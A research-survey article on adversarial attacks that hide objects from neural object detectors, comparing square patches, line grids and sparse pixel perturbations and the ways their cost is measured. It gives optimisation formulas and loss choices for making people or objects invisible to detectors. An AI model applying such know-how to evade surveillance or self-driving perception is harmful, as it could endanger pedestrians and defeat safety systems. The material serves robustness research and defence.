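# Hiding Objects from Detectors: Adversarial Patches, Grids and Sparse Pixel Changes Compared at Equal Cost

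## Hiding an object from a detector: patches, grids and scattered pixels

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and lists the objects in it, with a rectangle around each. Surveillance systems and self-driving cars use detectors to find people, vehicles and signs. A hiding attack changes the image so that the detector returns no acceptable rectangle for an object that is plainly there. Researchers also call this a vanishing, disappearing or evasion attack.

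The change that hides an object from a detector need not be large. It can be a painted square on someone's chest, a lattice of thin lines across the body, or a few hundred single pixels chosen by an optimiser. The main direct comparisons of these shapes date from 2020 to 2023. Comparing them fairly is hard because the result depends on the detector, the definition of "hidden", and how one measures the size of the change.

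### What a detector returns

A detector describes each object with a bounding box (four numbers that fix a rectangle), a class such as "person" or "bus", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To judge whether a box is in the right place, researchers compare it with one that a human annotator drew, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(A, B) = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The usual threshold is 0.5, which is fairly lenient. If a box is shifted sideways by a third of its width, its overlap with the original is two thirds of a box and their union is four thirds, so the IoU is exactly 0.5.

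Most of the candidate boxes that a network produces have scores near zero, so the operator sets a confidence threshold and the program discards every box below it. The choice of threshold affects every result reported afterwards. The field's usual accuracy figure is mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision (the share of reported boxes that are right) with recall (the share of real objects found) for each class, then averages over the classes. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) ran YOLOv3, a popular detector, without any attack on COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs. The mAP was 55.4% with the threshold at 0.001, 50.3% at 0.1 and 40.9% at 0.5. A high threshold also makes an object easier to hide, because the attacker doesn't have to lower its score as far.

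The boxes that pass the threshold still include duplicates, because several slightly different boxes can fit the same object well. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the next highest-scoring box that remains.

### One stage, two stages, or a fixed set

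SSD and YOLO are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and classes in a single pass. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) covers the image with a fixed set of "default boxes" of many sizes and proportions. For each box, the network predicts a score per class and a small correction to the box's position and shape. A 300 × 300 pixel image has 8,732 default boxes, and a 512 × 512 image has 24,564. A score threshold of 0.01 removes most of them, NMS with an IoU limit of 0.45 removes duplicates, and the program keeps at most 200.

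Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) used far fewer boxes in the original YOLO, described in *You Only Look Once*. They divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and had each cell predict two boxes, for 98 in all. They trained the confidence score to equal the probability that the box holds an object multiplied by the IoU between the predicted box and the true one, so a badly placed box should get a low score even when an object is there.

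Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. First, a small region proposal network rates about 20,000 reference boxes in a 1000 × 600 pixel image for "objectness", meaning how likely each is to hold an object of any class rather than background. NMS with a limit of 0.7 reduces these to about 2,000. A second network then classifies the best of them, up to 300 in the main tests, and adjusts their boxes. Mask R-CNN, another two-stage detector, also traces each object's outline in pixels. An attack on either detector can work at the first stage, so that no proposal covers the object, or at the second, so that the classifier labels a good proposal as background.

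*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR-type detectors, which output a fixed number of predictions all at once, most of them labelled "no object". Training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, so the network learns not to produce duplicates and needs no NMS.

### Why silencing one box is not enough

Suppose three boxes around one pedestrian score 0.92, 0.88 and 0.71. The user sees only the first, because NMS deletes the other two. If an attacker lowers the first box's score to 0.1, NMS keeps the second box, and the detector still reports the pedestrian at 0.88.

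Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, call this effect detection regeneration, so they judge an attack only after the whole pipeline has run, including NMS. SSD's redundancy comes from its training, which treats every default box that overlaps an object with an IoU above 0.5 as a correct answer. The network therefore learns to give high scores to many boxes at once, and a hiding attack has to push all of those scores below the detection threshold in the same image.

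Hiding is also only one way to break a detector. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on backdoors planted in a detector during training, distinguishes it from misclassification, where the box stays in place but carries the wrong label, and from the generation of "ghost" boxes over empty space. Which failure is worst depends on the use. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) concentrates on making red traffic lights pass for green and green for red, rather than on hiding them, on the grounds that a car can get their locations from a stored map. The goals also differ in difficulty. In *Out-of-the-box* (2025), which covers black-box attacks that work without access to the detector's gradients, one search method removed a prediction in 4.4% of cases but changed one in only 0.6%, under the same limit on the overall size of the change.

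The scoring rule determines whether a mislabelled object counts as hidden. Xu and colleagues count a person as hidden when no remaining *person* prediction matches them at an IoU of 0.5, so a pedestrian relabelled as a teddy bear counts as hidden. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, count an object as detected if some prediction has an IoU above 0.5 with it and a confidence above a threshold (0.5 for most of their detectors, 0.3 for two). Read literally, that rule ignores class, so the teddy bear would count as a detection. Both rules count an object as missed if the attack shifts its box until the IoU falls below 0.5, even though the detector still reports something right next to it. A success rate from one paper can therefore include detector failures that another paper would leave out.

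### Mask and texture

The attacker makes two decisions: which pixels to repaint, and in what colours. Write x for the original image, with every colour value between 0 and 1. The mask M holds a 1 for each pixel to repaint and a 0 everywhere else. The texture t holds the new colours. The attacked image is then

x′ = x(1 − M) + tM

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. If M is 0 at some pixel, the original colour stays; if M is 1, the texture replaces it completely. (Zhang and colleagues write the attack as x + tM, with t as something added to the image. The two forms reach the same images as long as the resulting colours are valid.) The number of ones in M is the pixel count, the simplest of several ways to state what an attack costs.

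With the mask fixed, finding a good texture is routine. The attacker starts from random colours, runs the detector on x′ and computes a loss L, a number that is high as long as the detector still finds the object. Backpropagation, the procedure that normally trains a network, then gives the gradient of L with respect to each colour value, that is, the direction in which a small change of colour would raise L. In training one would use gradients to adjust the network's weights. Here the weights stay frozen and the colours move instead:

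t ← clip₍₀,₁₎( t − α · sign(∇ₜL) )

The step size α is a small constant. The clip operation sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, because pixels can only range from black (0) to full white (1). The mask never changes. Texture values outside the mask have a gradient of zero because they do not appear in x′. Some attacks, including that of Zhang and colleagues, step along the gradient itself rather than its sign.

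Computing those gradients requires the detector's weights, so this is a white-box attack. The attacker can fit a perturbation to a single photograph (a per-image perturbation) or optimise one pattern over many photographs and reuse it on all of them (a universal perturbation). Universal perturbations take much more computation, and Lee and Kolter ran 300,000 updates to produce theirs.

For the loss, a typical choice comes from Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. In words, it is the objectness of the most object-like candidate anywhere in the image. In symbols,

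L_obj(x′) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x′)

where pᵢ is the probability, according to the detector, that candidate i contains an object. Taking the maximum deals with the problem of the runner-up box. As soon as one candidate has dropped, another becomes the maximum, and the next update works on that one. Zhang and colleagues use a loss with the same purpose, aimed at a single object: they maximise the probability that the detector assigns to "background" for it.

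### From the corner patch to the cardboard square

In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues at Google designed the first adversarial patch, a sticker meant to fool classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. It made them output "toaster" whatever else was in view. The patch did not work on detectors. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) showed that Faster R-CNN still recognised everything in a scene with the sticker in plain sight. They attributed this to the number of targets, since Faster R-CNN rates some 20,000 regions instead of giving one answer.

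DPatch was by default a square of 40 × 40 pixels in the top left corner of the image, usually well away from any object. During optimisation, the patch was treated as the only "correct" object in every image, so that the detector's candidate regions would gather there instead of around the real objects. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 75.10% to 2.90%. (The paper's text gives 0, but the per-class results do average 2.90.) For YOLO the paper lists a fall from 65.70% to 0.00%, but the per-class results average about 3.4%, which is also the figure that Lee and Kolter quote. Either way, the attack removed nearly all of the detectors' accuracy, but it was not quite a hiding attack. It aimed to reduce accuracy over the whole image, and mAP drops just as readily when boxes carry wrong labels as when they disappear. In one of the paper's examples, a bicycle is detected as a "sofa" and a "person", with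 a box that has shrunk to a dot.

Clipping gets so much attention because DPatch, as Lee and Kolter pointed out, never clipped its colours during optimisation, so a finished patch could contain values that no real image can hold. They repeated the attack on YOLOv3 alongside a simpler one of their own, which maximises the detector's ordinary training loss on the true objects. Without clipping, DPatch reduced mAP from 55.4% to 9.2% and their own patch reduced it to 0.25%. With clipping, the figures were 39.6% and 13.8%. Clipping doesn't account for all of that difference, because the clipped patches also had to work under random positions, rotations, sizes and lighting, while the unclipped ones stayed in the corner. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable, because both were tested under the same conditions each time. Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch did worse because a network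 can satisfy its loss by recognising the patch while still detecting everything else.

In 2019, Thys and colleagues designed a person-hiding patch, a cardboard square of about 40 × 40 cm meant to hide anyone who held it in front of their body from YOLOv2. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) recounts that earlier printed attacks on detectors had mostly targeted stop signs. People vary in appearance far more than stop signs do, so Thys and colleagues optimised the patch by pasting it onto photographs of many different pedestrians, with random rotation, scaling, noise and lighting. They also added two terms to the loss that favour printable colours and smooth transitions.

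They tried three versions of the main loss term. Minimising the score for the class "person" tended to make the detector mislabel people rather than miss them, and it still found 77.58% of them. Minimising the product of class score and objectness reduced this to 39.31%, though one such patch looked like a teddy bear and the detector labelled it as one. Minimising objectness alone worked best, reducing the figure to 26.46%. With a patch of random noise, the detector still found 87.14% of people, so covering part of the body accounts for only a small part of the effect.

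The baseline for those percentages is 100% by construction, because the team treated the detector's own boxes on the clean photographs as the truth. The percentages also describe patches pasted in digitally. For the printed version, the team provides only video footage and its own judgement that the patch "seems to work quite well", provided that the person holds it in the right place. *PBCAT* (2025) nonetheless credits this work with the first physically realisable patches against person detectors, and the printed shirts and fabrics that followed built on it.

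### Square, grid, scattered pixels

DPatch and the cardboard square have the same shape, but the formula for x′ allows M to be any set of pixels. Suppose a person's bounding box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the attacker can change about 900 pixels.

A square patch that uses the full budget covers one block of 30 × 30 pixels. It is like a sheet of paper held against someone's chest, which hides everything under it but leaves the head, arms and legs visible.

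The pixel limit allows a grid of three vertical and three horizontal lines, each one pixel thick, that cross the whole box (891 pixels, counting each crossing once). The person looks as if they are standing behind a window with very thin bars. The lines cover very little of the body, but they run from head to foot and are all connected.

A scattered perturbation uses the same budget on separate dots, covering about one in every 22 pixels of the box. An optimiser chooses where to place the dots, which can cluster wherever they disrupt detection most.

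The attacker fixes M in advance for the square and the grid, and optimises only the colours. For scattered pixels, the attacker must also choose M, and there are too many ways to pick 900 pixels out of 20,000 to try them all.

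## How the size of an attack is measured

Researchers usually measure the size of an attack by dividing the number of changed pixels by an area, because the share of a person that those pixels cover depends on how large the person appears. Nine hundred pixels cover very little of someone who fills the photograph, but may be enough to cover the whole body of a pedestrian at the far end of the street. Researchers don't all divide by the same area, so the percentages for the same change can differ by a factor of more than ten.

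### Three areas to divide by

Suppose an image of 500 × 500 pixels (250,000 in all) shows one person. The person's bounding box is 100 pixels wide and 250 tall, so it contains 25,000 pixels. Of these, 15,000 belong to the person and make up the silhouette. The other 10,000 are background, such as the areas beside the neck and between the legs.

The object share is the number of changed pixels divided by the number of pixels in the object's silhouette. Zhang and colleagues limited this share to 5% on COCO, 10% on two collections of street scenes, and about 15% when they tested their images on detectors not used in the optimisation. For the person in the example, 5% is 750 pixels. A square patch of that area is about 27 pixels wide, or 19 cm if the person is 1.75 m tall.

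The box share divides the same 750 pixels by the area of the bounding box, which gives 3%. It is easier to compute because detection datasets include boxes, whereas a person or another neural network has to trace a silhouette. Papers on person-hiding patches tend to fix the box share indirectly. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier attacks mostly used a patch of one relative size and scaled it to each target's box.

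The image share is the number of changed pixels divided by the number of pixels in the whole image, which here is 0.3%. *Suppress with a Patch* calls this measure "coverage" and gives 5.78% for a patch of 100 × 100 pixels in an image of 416 × 416. The measure was sensible there because the patch could lie anywhere and had to suppress every object in view, so no single object's area could serve as the denominator.

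Zhang, Hu and colleagues set the size of a patch by its edge rather than its area. For a box of width w and height h, with diagonal d, the edge is

l = c · d, where d = √(w² + h²)

They take c = 0.2 as the baseline, following Thys and colleagues. In the example the diagonal is 269 pixels, so the patch is 54 pixels wide, or 38 cm on a person of 1.75 m. That agrees well with the cardboard square of about 40 cm. The rule doesn't fix the box share, however, because

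box share = l² / (w · h) = c² · (w/h + h/w)

With c = 0.2, this is 8% for a square box, 11.6% for the person in the example and 17% for a box four times as tall as it is wide. The same c therefore changes a larger share of the box for a standing pedestrian than for a car seen from behind. Edge lengths also understate growth in area. Zhang, Hu and colleagues enlarge the patch up to a "relative size" of 1.5, which is 2.25 times the area.

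For the person in the example, the three common kinds of limit come to this:

| Limit | Pixels | Object share | Box share | Image share | Width as a square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the silhouette | 750 | 5% | 3% | 0.3% | 27 pixels |
| Edge of 0.2 box diagonals | 2,900 | 19% | 11.6% | 1.2% | 54 pixels |
| 2% of the image | 5,000 | 33% | 20% | 2% | 71 pixels |

An ordinary person-hiding patch is nearly four times as large as the 5% limit allows. Under a limit of 2% of the image, the attacker can repaint a third of the body, even though this limit sounds the strictest of the three.

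"Share" is a slightly misleading word, because the changed pixels need not lie on the object. DPatch, for instance, usually covered none of the objects it disrupted. Dividing the patch's area by the area of an object's silhouette still gives a ratio, but that ratio can exceed 100%.

### Smaller people and thinner lines

If the person is half as wide and half as tall, the box is 50 × 125 pixels and the silhouette covers 3,750 pixels. The 5% limit falls to 187 pixels, and the patch that follows the diagonal rule falls to 725, but the image limit is still 5,000. An attacker could change every pixel of the person and have 1,250 left over, so a missed detection would not show a weakness in the detector. A limit on the share of the image that can be changed is therefore tight for large objects and very loose for small ones.

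Object share solves this problem for square patches, because a patch and a silhouette both grow in two dimensions. It does not solve it for thin lines. Suppose an outline one pixel thick around the person takes 750 pixels, exactly 5% of the silhouette. If L is the length of the outline and A the area of the silhouette, its object share is L/A. At twice the width and height it is

2L / 4A = ½ · L/A

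so the outline now takes 1,500 pixels out of 60,000, or 2.5%. On the half-size person it takes 375 out of 3,750, or 10%. Under the same 5% limit, the attacker can draw the large person's outline two pixels thick, the medium person's one pixel thick, and only half of the small person's outline.

The same is true of grid lines. Image resolution also matters, because saving a photograph with twice as many pixels per side doubles the width and height of every object in pixels. A 5% object share is therefore not fully independent of scale. When a study compares outlines or grids with squares at an equal object share, the sizes of the objects in its images can affect the result.

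### What 0.32% of an image amounts to

One of the smallest figures in this literature comes from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *RPAttack*. They hid every object in the test images of VOC 2007, an older standard collection, from both YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN while changing 0.32% of the pixels on average. Next to the 5% of Zhang and colleagues, this looks like a sixteenth of the cost. But 0.32% is an image share and 5% is an object share, and the conversion is

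object share = image share × (image area / object area)

In a 500 × 500 image, 0.32% is 800 pixels. That is 5.3% of the example person, 21% of the half-size person, and 0.64% of a bus that fills half the image. Converting a share of the image into a share of the object therefore requires the object's size. Huang and colleagues also hide every object in view, so when an image holds several, the 800 pixels must hide all of them.

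Knowing the average object size would not be enough either. Suppose an attack changes 750 pixels in each of two images, one with the full-size person and one with the half-size person. The object shares are 5% and 20%, which average 12.5%, but dividing 750 by the average silhouette of 9,375 pixels gives 8%. Converting a published average properly requires the number of changed pixels and the object area for each image.

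The 0.32% is also the area the attack used, which was well below the limit of 2% of the image. Huang and colleagues minimised the changed area together with the number of boxes still detected. The attack used 0.45% on average, and a final pass that removed pixels with no effect on the outcome reduced this to 0.32%. If one paper reports a 2% limit and another reports 0.32% used, the two attacks may therefore change equally small areas.

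*Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection* (Bao, 2020) describes a 2020 contest that also set the limit at 2%, or 5,000 pixels in a 500 × 500 image. The score rewarded entrants for staying below that limit as well as for making boxes disappear. The 5% used by Zhang and colleagues is also a maximum. Their outlines could use less, and they gave the rival patches and grids the same area as the outline. This keeps the comparison fair, but the typical area in their tests may be somewhat below 5%.

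### Fixed budget or minimum cost

Once the unit is settled, researchers can compare attacks in two ways. They can set a fixed budget, letting every attack change the same number of pixels, and count how often each succeeds. Or they can look for the smallest change that makes each attack succeed.

Most of the large comparisons use a fixed budget, because it gives a result for every image, including those where the attack fails. But the results depend on the budget chosen. If it is generous, all the attacks succeed and the test can't separate them. The ranking of the attacks may also change with the budget. For example, one shape might hide 90% of objects at a 5% object share and 20% at 1%, while another hides 70% at 5% and 50% at 1%.

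Reporting the smallest attack that works avoids having to choose a size at which to compare attacks. *Category-wise Attack* (2020) defines its sparse attack on detectors as a search for the fewest pixels that must be changed to make the detector wrong. A simpler method is to try a few sizes. Liu and colleagues made DPatch in 20 × 20, 40 × 40 and 80 × 80 pixel versions to look for the smallest useful one. Each step quadruples the area, so this gives only a rough minimum.

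Zhang and colleagues used both methods. Besides running fixed-budget tests, they raised the limit step by step until DETR, the transformer detector, no longer found the person in an example photograph. The square patch needed about 30% of the object's area, and their outline needed less than 3%. This tenfold difference comes from a single picture chosen to illustrate the method, whereas the fixed-budget tests covered thousands of objects.

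Any such minimum is an upper bound on the smallest change that would work, because a better optimiser might find a smaller one. The average size also depends on how a paper treats objects that the attack never hides. If the paper averages over successes only, an attack that stops early on difficult images will appear to need smaller changes than one that continues until it hides the object.

A third design compares attacks that do equal damage. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tuned each attack on an image classifier to reduce the classifier's accuracy to one third of its normal value. They could then see which attacks concentrated their changes in the fewest places, without giving stronger attacks an advantage.

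### What a pixel count leaves out

The pixel count is called the ℓ0 "norm" of the perturbation. It counts every changed pixel as one, whether the pixel goes from black to white or becomes imperceptibly darker. An attacker who can change only a limited number of pixels therefore has an incentive to make each change as large as possible. *SparseFool* (2018), a paper on fooling classifiers, notes that few-pixel perturbations usually consist of such extreme values and are quite easy to see.

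Duhme and colleagues object to the count from the other direction. Very small changes are invisible anyway, they argue, so a measure of sparsity should hardly react to them. One of their two alternatives is the Hoyer measure. If cᵢ is the size of the change at position i, and there are N positions, it is

( √N − Σcᵢ / √(Σcᵢ²) ) / ( √N − 1 )

The Hoyer measure equals 1 when only one value changes and 0 when all change by the same amount. If we treat the example image as greyscale, with one value per pixel, turning 750 pixels from black to white gives a Hoyer measure of 0.95. Also shifting all the remaining pixels by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, raises the pixel count from 750 to 250,000, or from 0.3% of the image to 100%, but lowers the Hoyer measure only to 0.88. The two measures hardly disagree for a patch that replaces its pixels outright, but the difference matters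 for attacks that spread faint noise around a few strong changes.

The count also doesn't show where the pixels are. To address this, Huang and colleagues adopted a second limit from two earlier attacks, under which the changed pixels may form at most ten connected regions. This allows a square or a grid, each of which counts as one region, but rules out 750 separate dots.

Huang and colleagues ran their attack with and without the cap on the VOC images that contain sheep. Based on their published scores, the attack changed about 0.33% of the image without the cap and 0.62% with it, nearly twice the area. With the cap, it removed 98.4% of Faster R-CNN's boxes, compared with all of them without it. Two attacks with the same pixel limit are therefore not equally constrained if only one has to keep its pixels together.

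Spread can matter to the defender as well. In *DorPatch*, He, Ma and colleagues (2024) define an attack's "patch budget" as its number of pixels, but their main point is that the layout of those pixels determines whether a defence can remove them. They studied PatchCleanser, a defence for image classifiers that slides a blank mask over the image and checks whether the classification changes. A mask a little over 27 pixels wide can cover the 750-pixel square in the example, but a mask that covered 750 pixels scattered over the whole body would also hide the person. Scattering alone wasn't enough. An older attack with several separate stickers still failed because covering some of them spoiled the effect of the rest, so He and colleagues had to optimise their pattern to work even when partly covered.

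Making a patch larger, even a plain square one, both helps and hinders defences. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that defences locate larger patches more easily but protect the detector less well against them.

### Perceptual distance

None of these measures reflects whether a person would notice the changes. That is the main question for attacks that make faint changes everywhere, and area is useless for them because they change close to 100% of the image. Researchers have mostly measured these attacks with two other norms. L∞ is the largest change to any single colour value, and L2 is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

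In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (February 2026), Winter, Martini and colleagues tested how well these norms reflect visibility. They benchmarked four attacks that change the whole image, all on the VOC 2007 test images. EBAD and CAA try to make the detector mislabel objects, OSFD causes errors of any kind, and PhantomSponges makes the detector report objects that aren't there.

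They compared the norms with LPIPS, a perceptual distance. LPIPS measures how much the internal features of an image-recognition network (here, AlexNet) differ between the original and the altered image, so identical images have an LPIPS of 0. Earlier research had found that such distances match human judgements of similarity much better than pixel differences do.

The table shows the average size of each attack and its effect on YOLOv3, which had an mAP of 75.8% without any attack. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and ε is the attack's strength setting.

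| Attack | L∞ | L2 | LPIPS | mAP of YOLOv3 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 | 22.0% |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 44 | 4,797 | 0.13 | 12.3% |
| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 | 6.6% |
| PhantomSponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.23 | 63.7% |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56 | 9,464 | 0.31 | 6.0% |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 | 19.3% |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.62 | 18.1% |

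EBAD and CAA at ε = 10 have very different L∞ values because ε limits the total change to the finished image in EBAD, but only the change at each optimisation step in CAA. Matching the two attacks by their published settings therefore does not make them equal in size.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. EBAD at ε = 30 has a smaller L∞ than CAA at ε = 10, but its LPIPS is three times as high, and it does less damage to YOLOv3. OSFD has the smallest L∞, yet its LPIPS is nearly double that of the weakest EBAD setting. These two OSFD figures are not strictly comparable, because Winter and colleagues measured its L∞ at the size at which the attack works and its other distances after resizing the image back. Raising EBAD's ε from 10 to 50 makes the image look badly distorted but lowers the mAP by only another four points.

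Winter and colleagues suggest L2 as a more suitable limit because, they report, attacks with a lower L2 consistently had a lower LPIPS. Their figures contain one exception, the order of PhantomSponges and CAA at ε = 30.

Their reading of the LPIPS scale is more tentative, because it rests on their own impression and not on a study with viewers. They found changes hard to see below about 0.2 and obvious above 0.3. Scores also vary widely between images. For CAA at ε = 30, the mean is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.13, so many images fall on each side of their 0.3 threshold.

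The benchmark contains no hiding attacks, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with published code. A low mAP in its table doesn't necessarily mean that the detector missed the objects, since mAP also falls when the detector mislabels them. When Winter and colleagues ignored labels and scored only whether YOLOv3 located the objects, EBAD at ε = 30 reduced its accuracy by only 19.5%. They deliberately left out patches, arguing that patches are meant to be visible and that their cost lies in size, shape and realism. In their survey of earlier work, the column for perturbation cost is blank for most patch attacks, and they list a common standard for patches as future work.

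The two norms also ignore how the changed pixels are arranged, so they cannot distinguish between shapes. If 750 pixels turn from black to white in all three colour channels, L∞ is 255 and L2 is about 12,100, whether the pixels form a square, a grid or scattered dots. EBAD at ε = 30, which adds noise to the whole picture, has a similar L2. LPIPS does depend on the arrangement, so in principle one could use it to compare a patch with a grid of the same area.

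### Time and queries

The computing time needed to find a perturbation is a separate measure, and it doesn't track how visible the perturbation is. On the same graphics card, Winter and colleagues measured 17 seconds per image for EBAD, 44 for OSFD and 84 for CAA. CAA therefore takes about five times as long as EBAD to achieve its advantage in the table above.

For white-box attacks, papers often report the number of updates instead. Huang and colleagues allowed 2,000 updates per image on VOC 2007, while Lee and Kolter ran 300,000 to make a single universal patch that can be reused across images. If the per-image attack uses its full allowance each time, it reaches 300,000 updates after 150 images. Beyond that, the universal patch requires fewer updates in total.

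Without access to gradients, the attacker has to learn from the detector's outputs, and each trial image requires a query. Using more queries can reduce the number of pixels an attack needs to change, so a pixel count alone favors attacks that use many queries. Multiplying the changed area by the number of queries would give the same figure for an attack that changes 100 pixels after 10,000 queries and one that changes 10,000 pixels after 100 queries.

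## Why shape and position could matter at an equal pixel count

At an equal pixel count, an attacker who can change pixels anywhere can do everything a square patch can, and no experiment is needed to show this. In the example from the previous section, the person's silhouette covers 15,000 pixels and the attacker can change 750. A 27 × 27 square uses 729 of them. An attacker who can place the 750 pixels anywhere could pick the same 729 and give them the same colours. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, make the same point about image classifiers, noting that a patch of m × m pixels is a sparse attack on m² pixels that must be adjacent.

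If S(M, t) measures how well mask M and texture t hide the object, then

max S over all masks of k pixels ≥ max S over all squares of k pixels

because the second maximum runs over a smaller set. The same holds for grids and outlines. If a table nevertheless shows a square or a grid ahead of scattered pixels, either the search missed the best scattered pixels or it had to obey a further rule, such as a cap on the number of connected regions.

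Zhang and colleagues compared a fixed grid with PGD₀, an older method that can pick pixels anywhere in the image, under the same pixel limit. YOLOX, a one-stage detector, still found 8.4% of people after PGD₀ but only 5.3% after a grid of two lines in each direction. PGD₀ did worse even though it could have chosen the grid's pixels, so its search missed a better choice of pixels.

The inequality applies only to attacks optimised and scored on the same detector, since the best perturbation for one detector may fail on another. It also can't be used to rank a square against a grid, because neither set of masks contains the other.

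How much a sparse attacker gains over a patch attacker depends on where the sensitive pixels lie. Suppose a detector's score were a weighted sum of pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing pixel i could then move the score by at most |wᵢ|, the size of its weight. A sparse attacker can choose the k pixels with the largest weights, wherever they are, so the sum of those k weights limits how far the score can move. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) bounds the effect of a sparse attack on a network's first layer in this way. In a row of six pixels with weights 5, 0, 0, 4, 1, 1, a sparse attacker who can change two pixels could move the score by up to 9, while a patch attacker limited to two adjacent pixels could move it by only 5. If the weights were 5, 4, 0, 0, 1, 1, both attackers could move it by up to 9.

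### Too many masks to try

For a weighted sum, the attacker can choose the mask simply by sorting the weights. In a real detector, the effect of repainting one pixel depends on which others have changed. Two changes that do nothing separately can hide the object together, so ranking pixels one at a time is unreliable.

Trying every mask is infeasible, because the number of ways to choose 750 pixels out of 15,000 has nearly 1,300 digits. A 27-pixel square has only 16,576 possible positions inside the person's box of 100 × 250 pixels. *Adversarial Semantic Contour for Object Detection* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop paper on their outline attack, describes the choice of mask as NP-hard. No known method always finds the best answer to such problems in a time that grows only polynomially with their size.

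Gradients make the texture easy to optimise, but they help much less with the mask, because its values are 0 or 1 and can't change by a small amount. An attacker can allow fractional values during the search and round them at the end, but Zhang and colleagues point out that many detectors also contain steps that gradients can't pass through.

Another shortcut is to compute the gradient for the unchanged image and repaint the places where it is largest. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* that a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the current image, whereas an attack makes larger ones. Suppose the score falls steadily by 0.2 as pixel A goes from black to white, while for pixel B it stays flat at first and then drops by 0.5. The gradient at the start is larger for A, but repainting B lowers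 the score more.

Sun and colleagues tested the shortcut on aerial photographs. They divided each object's box into parts, chose some of the parts to attack, and changed the same number of pixels under each selection rule. Faster R-CNN's mAP, 88.3% on clean images, fell to 52.8% when they chose parts at random and to 50.0% when they followed the gradient. It fell to 47.8% when they blanked out each part in turn and chose those whose removal affected the detector most. Following the gradient was therefore slightly better than choosing at random, but worse than blanking out parts. Gradients may be a worse guide for patches, because they are more accurate for small changes and this attack limited each colour change to 10/255. The choice of parts mattered much less than the attack itself, which lowered mAP by about 35 points even with random parts.

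Another approach is to describe the mask with a few numbers that can vary smoothly. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, draw a closed curve as a sum of simple waves. Their more complex curves need 51 parameters, whereas a 224 × 224 image has more than 50,000 pixels. A differentiable formula converts the curve into pixels, so gradients can reshape it. They fixed the patch's colour and optimised only its outline, and could still hide people from detectors, which shows that shape can matter even without an adversarial texture. The attacker can no longer use separate dots or a lattice of lines, so the best possible attack may be weaker, but the search is more likely to come close to it.

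### How many features a shape reaches

A convolutional network turns the image into a coarser grid of cells and computes each cell's features from a limited part of the image, its receptive field. The usual explanation for the success of thin patterns is that, being spread out, they affect more cells for each pixel they change. Wu, Dai and Xia (2020) designed the grids and star-like shapes in *DPAttack* on this reasoning. Zhang, Wang and Ruan (2020), in *Fooling Object Detectors*, offered a similar conjecture for why lines had beaten blocks in that year's contest, and said that it still needed checking.

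As a simplification, suppose that each cell depends on its own square of 16 × 16 pixels and that these squares don't overlap. A 27 × 27 pixel patch then touches two or three cells in each direction, depending on its position, or about 7 cells on average. A line one pixel thick enters a new cell every 16 pixels. Three vertical lines down the person's box would use exactly 750 pixels and touch about 47 of the box's roughly 98 cells.

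These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out how strongly each cell changes. The square repaints about 107 of the 256 pixels in a typical cell it touches, while a line repaints 16, so the lines reach more cells but change each one less. Scattered dots could touch all 98 cells, with seven or eight changed pixels in each. The count doesn't show which balance between the number of cells reached and the change in each one hides the person best.

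Real receptive fields also overlap, and they can be much larger than 16 pixels. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, give a formula for the largest number of cells that a patch can reach along one side of the grid:

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

Here p is the patch's width, r the width of a receptive field, s the distance between neighbouring fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on a defence against patches that hide objects, relies on the same bound. With p = 27 and r = s = 16, the formula gives 3, as in the simple count. But for ResNet-50, a network that many detectors use to extract features, r is 483. If the cells were still 16 pixels apart, the formula would give 32 cells per side, more than a 500-pixel image has. A square in the middle of the picture would reach every cell, so lines could not reach more.

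In practice, though, the outer parts of a receptive field have little influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. For 20 layers of 3 × 3 filters with equal weights, the receptive field is 41 pixels wide, but by the paper's formula about 95% of the influence along one axis comes from the middle 15. The paper also found that this effective area grows during training. The cells of a trained detector therefore lie somewhere between 16-pixel cells and cells that depend equally on the whole image.

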